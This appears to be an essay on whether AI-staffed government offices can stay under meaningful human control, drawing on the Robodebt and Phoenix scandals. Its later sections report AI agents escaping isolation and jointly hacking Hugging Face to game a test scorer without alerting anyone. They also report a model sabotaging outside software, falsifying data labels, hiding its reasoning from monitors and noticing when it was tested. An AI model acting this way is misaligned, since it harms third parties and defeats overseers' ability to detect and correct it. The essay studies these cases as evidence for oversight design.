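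The government had other chances to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that debts based only on averaging had no legal basis. Human Services did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few people heard of his rulings. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalized.

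The following year, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March 2019 that the scheme was probably unlawful. The department dropped her debt, avoiding a ruling, while the scheme continued for months, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes. Advice in September from the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, finally led to the scheme's end in November, five years after the first legal warning.

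### What happened to the people named

The anti-corruption inquiry was slow. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in April 2024 to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the matter, and the investigation began in April 2025. It heard from 39 people in private hearings over 35 days and reported on 11 March 2026, eleven years after Withnell misled his colleagues.

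The report found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. Neither will be prosecuted for it. Both made important admissions to the investigators, but the law bars prosecutors from using such admissions in a criminal trial, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the remaining evidence would leave reasonable doubt. Investigators could establish who knew what partly because the witnesses had this protection. Finding out who is answerable can therefore conflict with punishing them.

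A separate disciplinary inquiry considered 16 officials and found in September 2024 that 12 had breached the public service's code of conduct. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had headed Human Services. Both had left the public service by then, so it could not penalise them, while officials still in their jobs faced sanctions such as reprimands, fines and demotion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had already recommended changing the law so that the service could investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against them.

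Some matters remain open. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay victims another A$475 million, and that a year later the funder of their class action was in an appeals court over the payout. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that an employee of the agency that succeeded Human Services alleges she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

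### When the inquiries disagree

The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission then questioned many of the same people but reached different conclusions about several of them.

In 2017 Human Services paid the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme, but PwC never delivered its final report. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told the firm not to provide it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that the instruction came from her deputy, Malisa Golightly, because Golightly managed the contract and was far more worried about criticism than Campbell was. This may well be right, but one of its reasons was that nobody had contradicted Campbell's sworn denial, and Golightly could not have done so because she had died before the Royal Commission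 began.

The disagreement about Morrison matters more for tracing. In February he had read that the law would have to change, and in March he took a proposal to cabinet that said it would not. The Royal Commission concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he failed to ask why, which it considered an obvious inquiry.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency. Departments often disagreed at first and resolved the matter later, and ministers treated the final version as a guarantee from the heads of both departments. His budget proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio. Other departments checked it too, and the finance department must have understood that the savings came from averaging, yet none of them objected. Even the two officials whom Withnell had misled soon realized that the scheme used averaging.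 By then they had accepted his department's view that it was no different in principle from an older practice of averaging as a last resort.

This is an unusually clear case of Thompson's problem. Each person relied on a check that somebody else was supposed to have made, and most of them may have been honest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also distinguished personal fault from ministerial responsibility, the convention that a minister answers to parliament for a department whether or not the minister did anything wrong. A parliamentary system therefore always has someone who ought to know that others will hold them responsible, which nearly guarantees that part (b) is met. But the convention gives the minister no information, so it doesn't help meet part (a).

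Clearing Morrison of corruption does not settle whether he met part (a) of the tracing condition. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked whether he was dishonest, whereas part (a) requires that he was *in a position* to understand what the scheme would do. He had signed a memo that described the method and the legal obstacle, which is enough on a generous reading of "in a position". On a stricter reading, signing a memo does not by itself put a busy minister who isn't a lawyer in a position to understand the scheme. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify which reading they intend.

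Tracing doesn't depend on Morrison, though. Withnell knew how the scheme worked and was one of the senior officials responsible for it. He may have come to believe it was lawful, but he was well placed to see that averaging would miscalculate many people's income and that they would have good reason to blame him. At least one person in Robodebt, and probably several, met both parts of the condition as written.

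### Able and motivated

So both scandals pass, although nobody stopped either of them for years. That may seem wrong because tracing was meant to do more than identify people to name in a report. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes.

Robodebt did badly by that measure. Collins and Gladman had doubts about the scheme but could not end it, and Withnell, who had influence over it, wanted it to go ahead. Leon, who became head of Human Services in 2017, comes closest to having both the power and the motive. She raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with her chief counsel in 2018, but it continued for more than a year. She disputes the disciplinary findings against her and says she ordered her staff to stop the scheme when ministers delayed. Two weeks after the government announced the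 end of debts based only on averaging, she lost her post in a restructuring. Similarly, Foote wanted to stop the false figures at the Phoenix hospital but didn't run it, and the managers who did had targets to meet.

Part (b) is meant to motivate people to prevent harm by making them expect blame for it. In these cases the expectation of blame often had the opposite effect. Schedulers falsified dates because their managers would have to answer for long waits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought PwC's report disappeared because Human Services feared it would leak. Officials who expect to be judged by what becomes public can protect themselves by preventing the harm or by hiding it, and hiding it is often quicker.

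A defender of the account can reply that part (b) requires an understanding that *legitimate* moral reactions are possible, which is closer to accepting responsibility than to fearing a bad headline. This is a fair reading, but it makes the condition much harder to meet. It also makes the condition much harder to verify, because the two states of mind look alike in an organization's records until something goes wrong.

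The Royal Commission's remedies are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a decision also have the relevant knowledge, without relying on anyone's conscience. Anyone submitting a proposal to cabinet would have to state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. Agency heads would have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. Departments that choose not to finalize draft legal advice would have to record why. The measures on cabinet proposals and the Ombudsman are now in place. The National Anti-Corruption Commission regarded them as sufficient to prevent corrupt conduct of the same type, but no one has yet tested them on a scheme that a government badly wants.

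### How demanding is tracing?

Read literally, the tracing condition is easy for a human bureaucracy to meet, because it requires only one well-placed person. When many people contribute to a harm, it is difficult to divide the blame fairly, but usually at least one of them meets both parts of the condition. Tracing would fail only if the people who knew about the problem stayed separate from the people answerable for it. In Robodebt, two departments barely shared their legal advice, but that separation ended within months. Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by "Nobody", yet the responsible people in Robodebt could be identified by name and job title.

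If tracing requires someone able and motivated to prevent the harm, it is much harder to meet, and both organizations failed to meet it for long periods. Read too strictly, this version would count every lasting harm as a failure, since anyone able and willing to stop the harm would have done so. A reasonable version would require that somebody with authority had the information and a real incentive to act on it in good time. The account does not specify how soon that is, just as it does not specify how much responsiveness is sufficient.

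We can't tell from two scandals how often bureaucracies meet either version of the standard. These two are famous because the harm was large and the correction late, so they are worse than typical. But most mistakes never get a Royal Commission, and smaller ones may go on for years without anybody looking for the person who knew. In ordinary cases the literal version is easy to meet. A caseworker who refuses a claim generally knows what the refusal means for the claimant, and the claimant can ask her or her office to justify it. Failures of the stricter version seem most likely where harm comes from a routine that saves money or meets a target, because the people with the power to change the routine benefit from it.

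Tracing therefore can't support the demandingness objection's claim that human bureaucracies were *never* under meaningful human control. They usually meet the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, even in scandals. A defender of the objection can apply the stricter version to Phoenix and Robodebt, but this would show only that human organizations sometimes fail badly. The people who ran the inquiries already thought so and did not regard it as a reason to expect less of such organizations.

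## Does the speed of AI staff justify a stricter standard?

Robodebt lasted more than four years, so courts, ministers and journalists had time to stop it. A much faster office might not have given them that time. This is one reason to doubt the demandingness objection's second premise, that human-staffed and AI-staffed organizations are relevantly alike. On this argument, people could tolerate loose control over human bureaucracies because officials worked slowly enough for outsiders to catch their mistakes in time.

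*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) applies the argument to courts. A court can normally halt an unlawful action in progress by issuing an injunction. If AI systems act fast and in coordination across a government, the action may be over before a judge has heard the case. The people it harmed would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder, especially against the federal government, and may not repair the damage.

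Rozenshtein (2025) illustrates the point with an invented case in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. A foreign military's AI probes the American power grid at 3:47 one morning. An American system chooses to counterattack within about a second and disables the other side's air defences within three minutes of the probe. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president over breakfast, and the leaders of Congress from the television news. Rozenshtein suggests that the friction in a human bureaucracy may be "a feature, not a bug".

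His example shows that nobody could correct a mistake in the system's protocols once it had started to act. Someone may still have been in control, because a person had approved those protocols in advance, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow control from that far away.

### Counting the wrong decisions

For an office that handles many similar cases, a simple formula makes the argument more exact:

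wrong decisions before correction = decisions per day × error rate × days until correction.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 officials each make 20 decisions a day, that 2% of these are wrong because of a fault, and that it takes 30 days to find and fix it. The office makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 200 are wrong, so it makes 6,000 wrong decisions before the fault is fixed. If AI agents do the same work 100 times faster with the same error rate, they make 20,000 wrong decisions a day. To keep the total to 6,000, someone must find and fix the fault within 0.3 days, or about seven hours.

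A lower error rate would allow more time. If the agents were wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit would be about 14 hours, and if they were wrong in 0.02% of cases, it would be the full 30 days. Faster work therefore makes an office more dangerous unless its accuracy or the speed of correction improves enough to compensate. Correction by courts and parliaments will probably not become 100 times faster.

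The formula also assumes that the office never runs out of work. A million decisions a day is far more than the number of new disability claims in any country, so agents in the benefits office would soon clear the backlog and then wait for people to apply. With a fixed stock of cases, the formula becomes

wrong decisions before correction = error rate × the smaller of (cases in stock) and (decisions per day × days until correction).

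Say the minister orders a review of 300,000 people who already receive the benefit. The officials need 30 days and the agents about seven hours. If nobody intervenes, both make 6,000 wrong decisions. But if a court halts the review on the tenth day, the officials will have made only 2,000 of them, while the agents will have made all 6,000 on the first day. Speed is therefore most worrying when an office can create its own work, for instance by reopening old cases or looking for people to penalise. Processing new applications faster mostly benefits the applicants.

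Some wrong decisions are worse than others because they are harder to reverse. Once someone has told them which decisions were wrong, AI staff can restore a payment as quickly as they stopped it, but they can't undo a deportation in the same way.

### When every desk makes the same mistake

The error rate in the formula is an average, and the same average can come with very different risks. If 500 officials decide 10,000 cases a day and make their mistakes independently, they will get about 200 wrong each day, almost always between 160 and 240. Copies of one AI model share their faults. In the extreme case, a fault affects every file or none, so the office makes no mistakes on 98 days out of 100 and gets all 10,000 cases wrong on each of the other two. The average is still 200 a day, but an appeals body that can correct 240 decisions a day would need about six weeks to correct the errors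 from one bad day.

A small correlation is enough to make a difference. If each of n decisions is wrong with probability p, and the correlation between the errors in any two of them is ρ, then

variance of the share that is wrong = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero as the office decides more cases, but if ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In the example, a correlation of only 0.01 increases the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, from 14 wrong decisions a day to about 141.

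Using several models would help only if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues tested this on more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce about 33%. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions and the models are now old, so the figures may not carry over to benefit decisions. Still, they suggest that buying models from two suppliers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

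Human officials also make mistakes together when they share a routine or follow an unlawful rule. When AI staff share a fault, engineers can remove it from all of them at once, whereas a director who wants to change 500 people's habits has to retrain them. But shared faults also make bad days worse in an AI-staffed office, so it is more important that somebody notices the first one quickly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

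In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for others and to reach the internet.

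In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers mostly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could make cheating look legitimate.

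The attack moved fast. One agent found a first way into Hugging Face's data at about 4:40 on the morning of 11 July (all times are UTC). The share of agents on the board taking part soon rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By the afternoon they had much deeper access, and by early the next morning they had spread through a good deal of the company's infrastructure. At about 1:30 on 12 July, roughly 21 hours after the first success, many of the agents stopped running, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

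The people responsible for the agents found out much later:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks out the last of them on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
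| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had carried out an attack whose main phase lasted less than a day. The victim noticed first, as in McCubbins and Schwartz's fire-alarm oversight, but by then the agents had obtained private code and some internal data.

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but few acted on this. Wijk and colleagues report one agent that decided not to take part and a few that avoided particular steps. They found three to six that considered alerting a human and none that did. These counts are uncertain because the investigators had to use AI to search about 1,300 very long transcripts.

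The case also shows how errors can fail to average out. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, and hundreds of them acted on the same false belief, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents had already worked out the answers they needed, so the attack gained them nothing. Shared origins don't explain everything, because the rest were copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and they joined in too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the message board. Those that did find it learned the false belief from one another, as office colleagues might.

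This was a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the model behind most of the attack was not meant for release, so the test doesn't show how often agents in a benefits office would misbehave. It is better evidence about the delay, because a company with expert staff and strong reason to watch these particular agents was more than a week behind them.

### Can monitoring keep up?

One reply is that monitoring can be automated as easily as the work. A second AI system could read every decision as the first one makes it and stop anything suspicious within seconds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The company already offers customers a mode where another model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that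 this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

That result is encouraging, though it comes from the company that sells the product, and from runs that it already knew to be harmful. A reviewer also has to let most harmless actions through, or people will learn to ignore it, and it has to make different mistakes from the system it reviews. If caseworkers get 2% of cases wrong and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of their errors, only 0.2% of decisions remain wrong. A reviewer that is a copy of the caseworker might miss nearly all of them. Wijk and colleagues saw something similar when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically.

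Detecting a problem is also only the first part of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, at machine speed, about a similar test. Staff traced the activity to the agents but quickly, and wrongly, advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the company closed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests within days. The leaders handling that outage didn't know about the message board or see its significance.

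An office could remove this step by letting the monitor halt the work automatically. That seems a reasonable precaution for benefit decisions, since a false alarm would only delay some files until a person looked at them.

Automated monitoring is much less useful against an unlawful policy. A monitor compares what staff do with what they are supposed to do, and the staff who sent Robodebt's notices were following instructions. Somebody outside the department had to decide that the instructions were illegal. A government that wants an unlawful result also has no reason to build a monitor that would prevent it, which is the situation that most concerns O'Keefe and colleagues. They ask whether engineers could design government AI to comply automatically with court orders, or to send live updates to congressional committees. Such designs would help a court or committee that had already decided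 to act, but a judge would still need time to hear both sides, and the office might finish in only seven hours.

### Can the work wait?

If the correction can't be made faster, the work can be made slower. Rearranging the formula gives the highest safe pace:

decisions per day = wrong decisions one is willing to risk ÷ (error rate × days until correction).

With a limit of 6,000 wrong decisions, a 2% error rate and a 30-day delay in detecting errors, the agents may make 10,000 decisions a day, the same number as the human office. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one day, they may make 300,000 a day. The daily limit therefore needn't be permanent, and it rewards an office for improving its checks.

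An office can also let the agents work quickly but delay the effect of their decisions. The agents could finish the minister's review in an afternoon and write to everybody whose payment they propose to stop, but the payments would not stop until a month later. That would give claimants time to object and a court time to step in. People the agents found eligible would lose nothing by waiting, and new awards could start at once. Alternatively, the agents could work in stages, deciding 1,000 cases first and the rest only after people have examined those.

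Human bureaucracies already work under rules like these. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, because a hearing afterwards comes too late for someone with nothing else to live on. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

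Having a person approve each decision is a less promising way to slow the agents down. If the benefits office kept its 500 officials as reviewers and let the agents work at full speed, each official would have to approve 2,000 decisions per working day, or one every 14 seconds. Rozenshtein warns that such requirements can become rubber-stamping. He also points out that a president can veto legal limits on executive AI or interpret them narrowly. Any limit on pace has the same weakness, because the people it restrains are often the ones who apply it.

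Some work can't wait. A system that defends a power grid against an attack lasting seconds is useless if it must pause for even a minute. In such cases people have to exercise control beforehand, by deciding which responses the system may choose. For example, they could let it block an intruder on its own, but not attack a foreign country's air defences.

### Did slowness protect anyone?

Defenders of AI staffing can also point out that slow bureaucracies did plenty of harm. In Robodebt and Phoenix, people had years to intervene because the bureaucracies were slow, but for most of that time they didn't. The veterans on the waiting lists were harmed by the delay itself. Human officials can also act faster than a court can stop them. In March 2025 a federal judge told the US government to turn round planes carrying Venezuelan deportees to El Salvador, but the planes landed there anyway.

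These examples weaken the idea that friction reliably protects liberty, but they don't show that speed is harmless. In Robodebt, the eventual correction spared everybody who would have received a notice after November 2019. If the department had been able to send every notice in the first month, the correction would have come too late to spare anyone, and the scheme's critics could only have argued about refunds. The value of slowness depends on how likely someone is to intervene in the extra time. That likelihood may be low in a badly run department, but it is rarely zero.

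### The same standard in fewer hours

Whether the standard is stricter for AI staff depends on whether we measure delay in days or in wrong decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how soon an office must respond when facts or reasons change. AI staff must respond within hours where human officials could take a month, but the limit in wrong decisions is the same for each office, at 6,000. Counting wrong decisions seems better, since a claimant who loses her income is no worse off if the office also decided a million other cases that day. The same goes for the stricter version of tracing, where acting "in good time" means acting sooner when staff are faster.

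Speed therefore supports limiting the pace of work to how fast people can find and correct mistakes, but it does not by itself support a stricter standard. If an AI-staffed office worked at the same pace as a human one, with the same error rate and equally good checks, speed would be no reason to demand more of it. If its errors were more correlated, it would need a lower limit or a larger reserve of people to handle appeals, but so would a human office whose staff all followed one untested routine.

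When a single act can do irreversible harm before anyone could react, correction comes too late, so control has to be exercised entirely in advance. This applies to human staff too. The US Air Force requires two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile, a rule it adopted because of the harm one person could do in a few minutes.

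## Are AI staff harder to understand than human officials?

To control a system entirely in advance, people have to know what it will do. Predicting this seems harder with AI staff, because the models behind them learn from examples how to decide, and even their designers often can't explain why a model gave one answer instead of another. If human officials are easier to understand, anyone making the demandingness objection can't treat the two kinds of staff as alike.

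The complaint that AI is "opaque" can refer to at least three things:

- *Hidden reasons.* Nobody knows why a decision-maker decided a particular case one way and not the other.
- *Hidden work.* The head of an organization doesn't know what its staff are doing.
- *Secrecy.* People inside an organization know what it is doing but keep courts, legislators or the public from finding out.

Each can occur without the others. Anyone could understand Robodebt's division by 26, for example, but few people outside the departments knew about the legal advice against it.

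### Do officials know their own reasons?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. It accepts that someone who is refused bail or a loan should get an explanation. But when a judge explains a sentence, she names the considerations that mattered and perhaps says which weighed most, and she couldn't describe what happened in her brain.

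The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining a thing's behaviour: by its physical make-up, by its design, or by its beliefs and aims, as if it were a rational agent. He called the third the intentional stance. People explain their own decisions this way, so Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should normally take the same form. Requiring engineers to expose a model's inner workings sets a stricter standard for models than for judges. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the transparency we require should depend on a decision's stakes, not on who or what makes it.

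Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the best-known evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In one test, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, almost everybody denied it.

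In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and acted either friendly or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, and so found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. But they reported the opposite, that these features had made them dislike him. A benefits caseworker who dislikes a claimant could likewise come to believe that the claimant's story was evasive, and write that in the file.

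Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe how they reach a decision. They explain it with a theory of what usually influences such decisions, and they are right when the theory happens to fit. In a test with a passage from a novel, readers said that certain details had increased its emotional impact, but leaving them out made no measurable difference. People who read the version without these details predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports probably came from the same general beliefs as the predictions.

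These were small studies, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking test has been misread, because position was a cause of the decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. That may be a fair point about introspection, but it doesn't much help a claimant who was refused because of her file's place in the pile. An accurate account of the caseworker's thinking would leave out that cause, which is what she most needs to know.

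More recent evidence suggests that people can describe how they make choices more accurately than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several features and then say how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and those that best fitted the person's choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the overall method they had used, two to three times as many as would by guessing.

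A similar experiment on AI had encouraging results too. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained language models on example decisions that followed randomly chosen weights, then asked the models to report those weights. The models did this well, and further training improved their reports, even about weights that the researchers had not trained into them.

So Hill's first premise is plausible if it is about how well decision-makers can report their own reasons. People and models both report them imperfectly, and nobody has shown that caseworkers do it much better. We may trust people more partly because we wrongly believe we understand how they decide. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues think this is why we ask for less explanation from judges, recruiters and doctors.

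### When the reasons are not enough

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues with two arguments for a stricter standard. One is that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims can leave out what matters. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. But investigators needed to know that the system relied on a single sensor, which had failed, and that a different design could have prevented the crash.

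Günther and Kasirzadeh add that we should make important decisions as transparent as we reasonably can. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can inspect or rewire a brain. People are therefore also more responsible for how an algorithm decides than for how another person does.

This argument is convincing about the aircraft, but human offices are designed too. Investigators had to look at the target and the staffing, as well as the schedulers' beliefs, to understand why schedulers in Phoenix entered false dates. A ministry that demands a human office's targets and rulebook, and an AI office's instructions and test results, applies the same principle to both. The AI office has to disclose more only because inspectors can examine more of it.

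Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about models that have no recognizable beliefs. A program that finds dogs in photographs might rely on some complicated product of the colour values of four pixels, which doesn't correspond to any statement like "it thinks dogs have four legs". Engineers can produce a simpler approximation in words, but they may be unable to check whether it matches what the program does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such systems we have to rely on explanations of the design.

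But a full description of the design may not help either. If the model contains billions of numbers, a claimant could not learn from a printout of them why she lost her payment. Perhaps nobody should use such a model to decide claims unless people can establish what it responds to by testing it from the outside. Unlike the dog finder, today's AI agents also write out reasons in ordinary language, but those reasons may not be the ones that determined the result.

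### An unfamiliar kind of mind

Hill rejects the second premise. He thinks that even if people are as opaque as AI, AI is opaque in a different way, and this difference is what worries us. We predict other people largely by assuming they resemble us. A legislator can know, without ever meeting a particular caseworker, that the caseworker will get tired on Friday afternoon, might be tempted by a bribe, and will probably hesitate to cut off a dying man's benefits. Laws against bribery and limits on working hours depend on such knowledge.

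The same assumptions can fail with AI. The British government's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking tasks. In some runs, the model went beyond the computers it was supposed to attack and tried to insert malicious code into other people's open-source software. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the model could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled that out. Most people hired to test a company's security would know without being told that they may not sabotage other companies.

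Our knowledge of people is less reliable than it feels, though. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants denied that the others' presence had influenced them, and people who heard the experiments described didn't expect it to have an effect. Shared psychology helps us anticipate greed and pity better than the effects of a crowd or a queue. Legislators also have centuries of experience with how officials go wrong, but only a few years with AI agents.

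### Running the same case again

Testers can make up for some of this unfamiliarity by re-running an AI agent's cases with one fact changed, which tests tracking almost directly.

Suppose a claimant in the disability benefits office has missed an assessment. The office has asked why, and its rules excuse people who were receiving treatment but not people who were busy with something else. A tester prepares five versions of her file and submits each to the agent 100 times, clearing its memory between runs. The invented results are:

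| Reply in the claimant's file | Correct decision | Payments stopped (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | Stop | 92 |
| Hospital's letter: she was a patient that day | Continue | 4 |
| Same letter, but she lives in another district | Continue | 5 |
| Hospital's letter: she was visiting a friend that day | Stop | 7 |
| Clinic's letter, without the word "hospital": she was having an operation | Continue | 88 |

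The hospital's letter reduces how often the agent stops payments by 88 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of this difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain it. Her district, which shouldn't matter, makes no clear difference. The last two versions show that the agent was responding to a letter from a hospital, whatever the letter said, much as the image classifier was responding to snow. A tester who stopped after three versions would have wrongly concluded that the agent was responding to the relevant fact.

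The tester can then check whether the office tracks its principals' reasons as well as the facts. She adds an instruction from the minister to offer every claimant a second appointment before stopping a payment, and reruns all five versions. If the agent still stops payments in the first version, it isn't responding to the minister. She should also repeat the test on several hundred files, since one claimant's file may be unusual.

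A director can't test how a letter affects a human caseworker's decision by giving the caseworker a second version of the file, because the caseworker would remember the first. Giving the versions to different caseworkers would mix the effect of the letter with differences between the officials. Researchers sometimes send matched fictitious applications to many officials, which can show how an office treats two groups on average. They still can't find out what a particular official would have done if one line in a file had been different.

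Testers already use re-runs to study AI models. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 runs with false labels, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. This is evidence that the model responds to a moral reason when the instructions state it, although a reliable employee would record the data correctly without the explanation.

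Rare faults take many runs to find. A tester who ran the Apollo task only 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no false labels from Astra. She would need about 1,800 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Results from one model may also be a poor guide to another. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of the same task, about 200 times Astra's rate. An office that replaces its model therefore needs to repeat its tests, even if the new model comes from the same company.

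### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Overseers can re-run a case to find out what changes an agent's decision, without reading the agent's explanation. They also want to read explanations, partly because nobody can test every case in advance. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read it and raise an alarm if, for example, it shows the agent planning to cheat.

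That works only if the text contains the reasoning that mattered. OpenAI checks this with a method similar to Nisbett and Wilson's. Testers change something in a task, such as adding a hint, and measure whether the change affects the model's answers. Then they test whether a monitor that reads only the written reasoning can detect the effect. In one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the change shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its written reasoning looked independent of the change. As with the shoppers, the stated reasons were plausible but omitted the one that the experimenters knew had made a difference.

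Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the influence more often than its predecessor's did. A claimant might learn more from the decision letter than an inspector would from the agent's notes.

Across its tests, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It was often shorter and sometimes almost empty. When told that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less, and occasionally escaped detection as a result. In a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning, Astra scored 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. AISI's tests suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

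It is uncertain why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. Astra's design lets it repeat some of its internal calculations before producing any words, but OpenAI says it is quite confident that this did not cause the increase. OpenAI found that the control grew during training, along with the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

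OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies the evidence that Astra can evade monitors, which comes largely from tests in which the company instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and considers it better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, but the monitor may also have raised fewer flags because there was less information in Astra's reasoning.

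Ministers have never been able to read their officials' thoughts, so even a poor chain of thought from an AI agent is more than they get from human staff. But they risk treating it as a full record of why the agent acted. A director who relied on it could miss that the hospital's letterhead had influenced the agent, which the re-runs would reveal. A caseworker's written reasons can mislead in the same way, but courts and appeal bodies have long experience of checking them against the evidence.

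### Behaving differently during a test

Re-runs are only useful if agents treat a test like a real case. Apollo counted how often models mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at its highest level. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's real dispositions.

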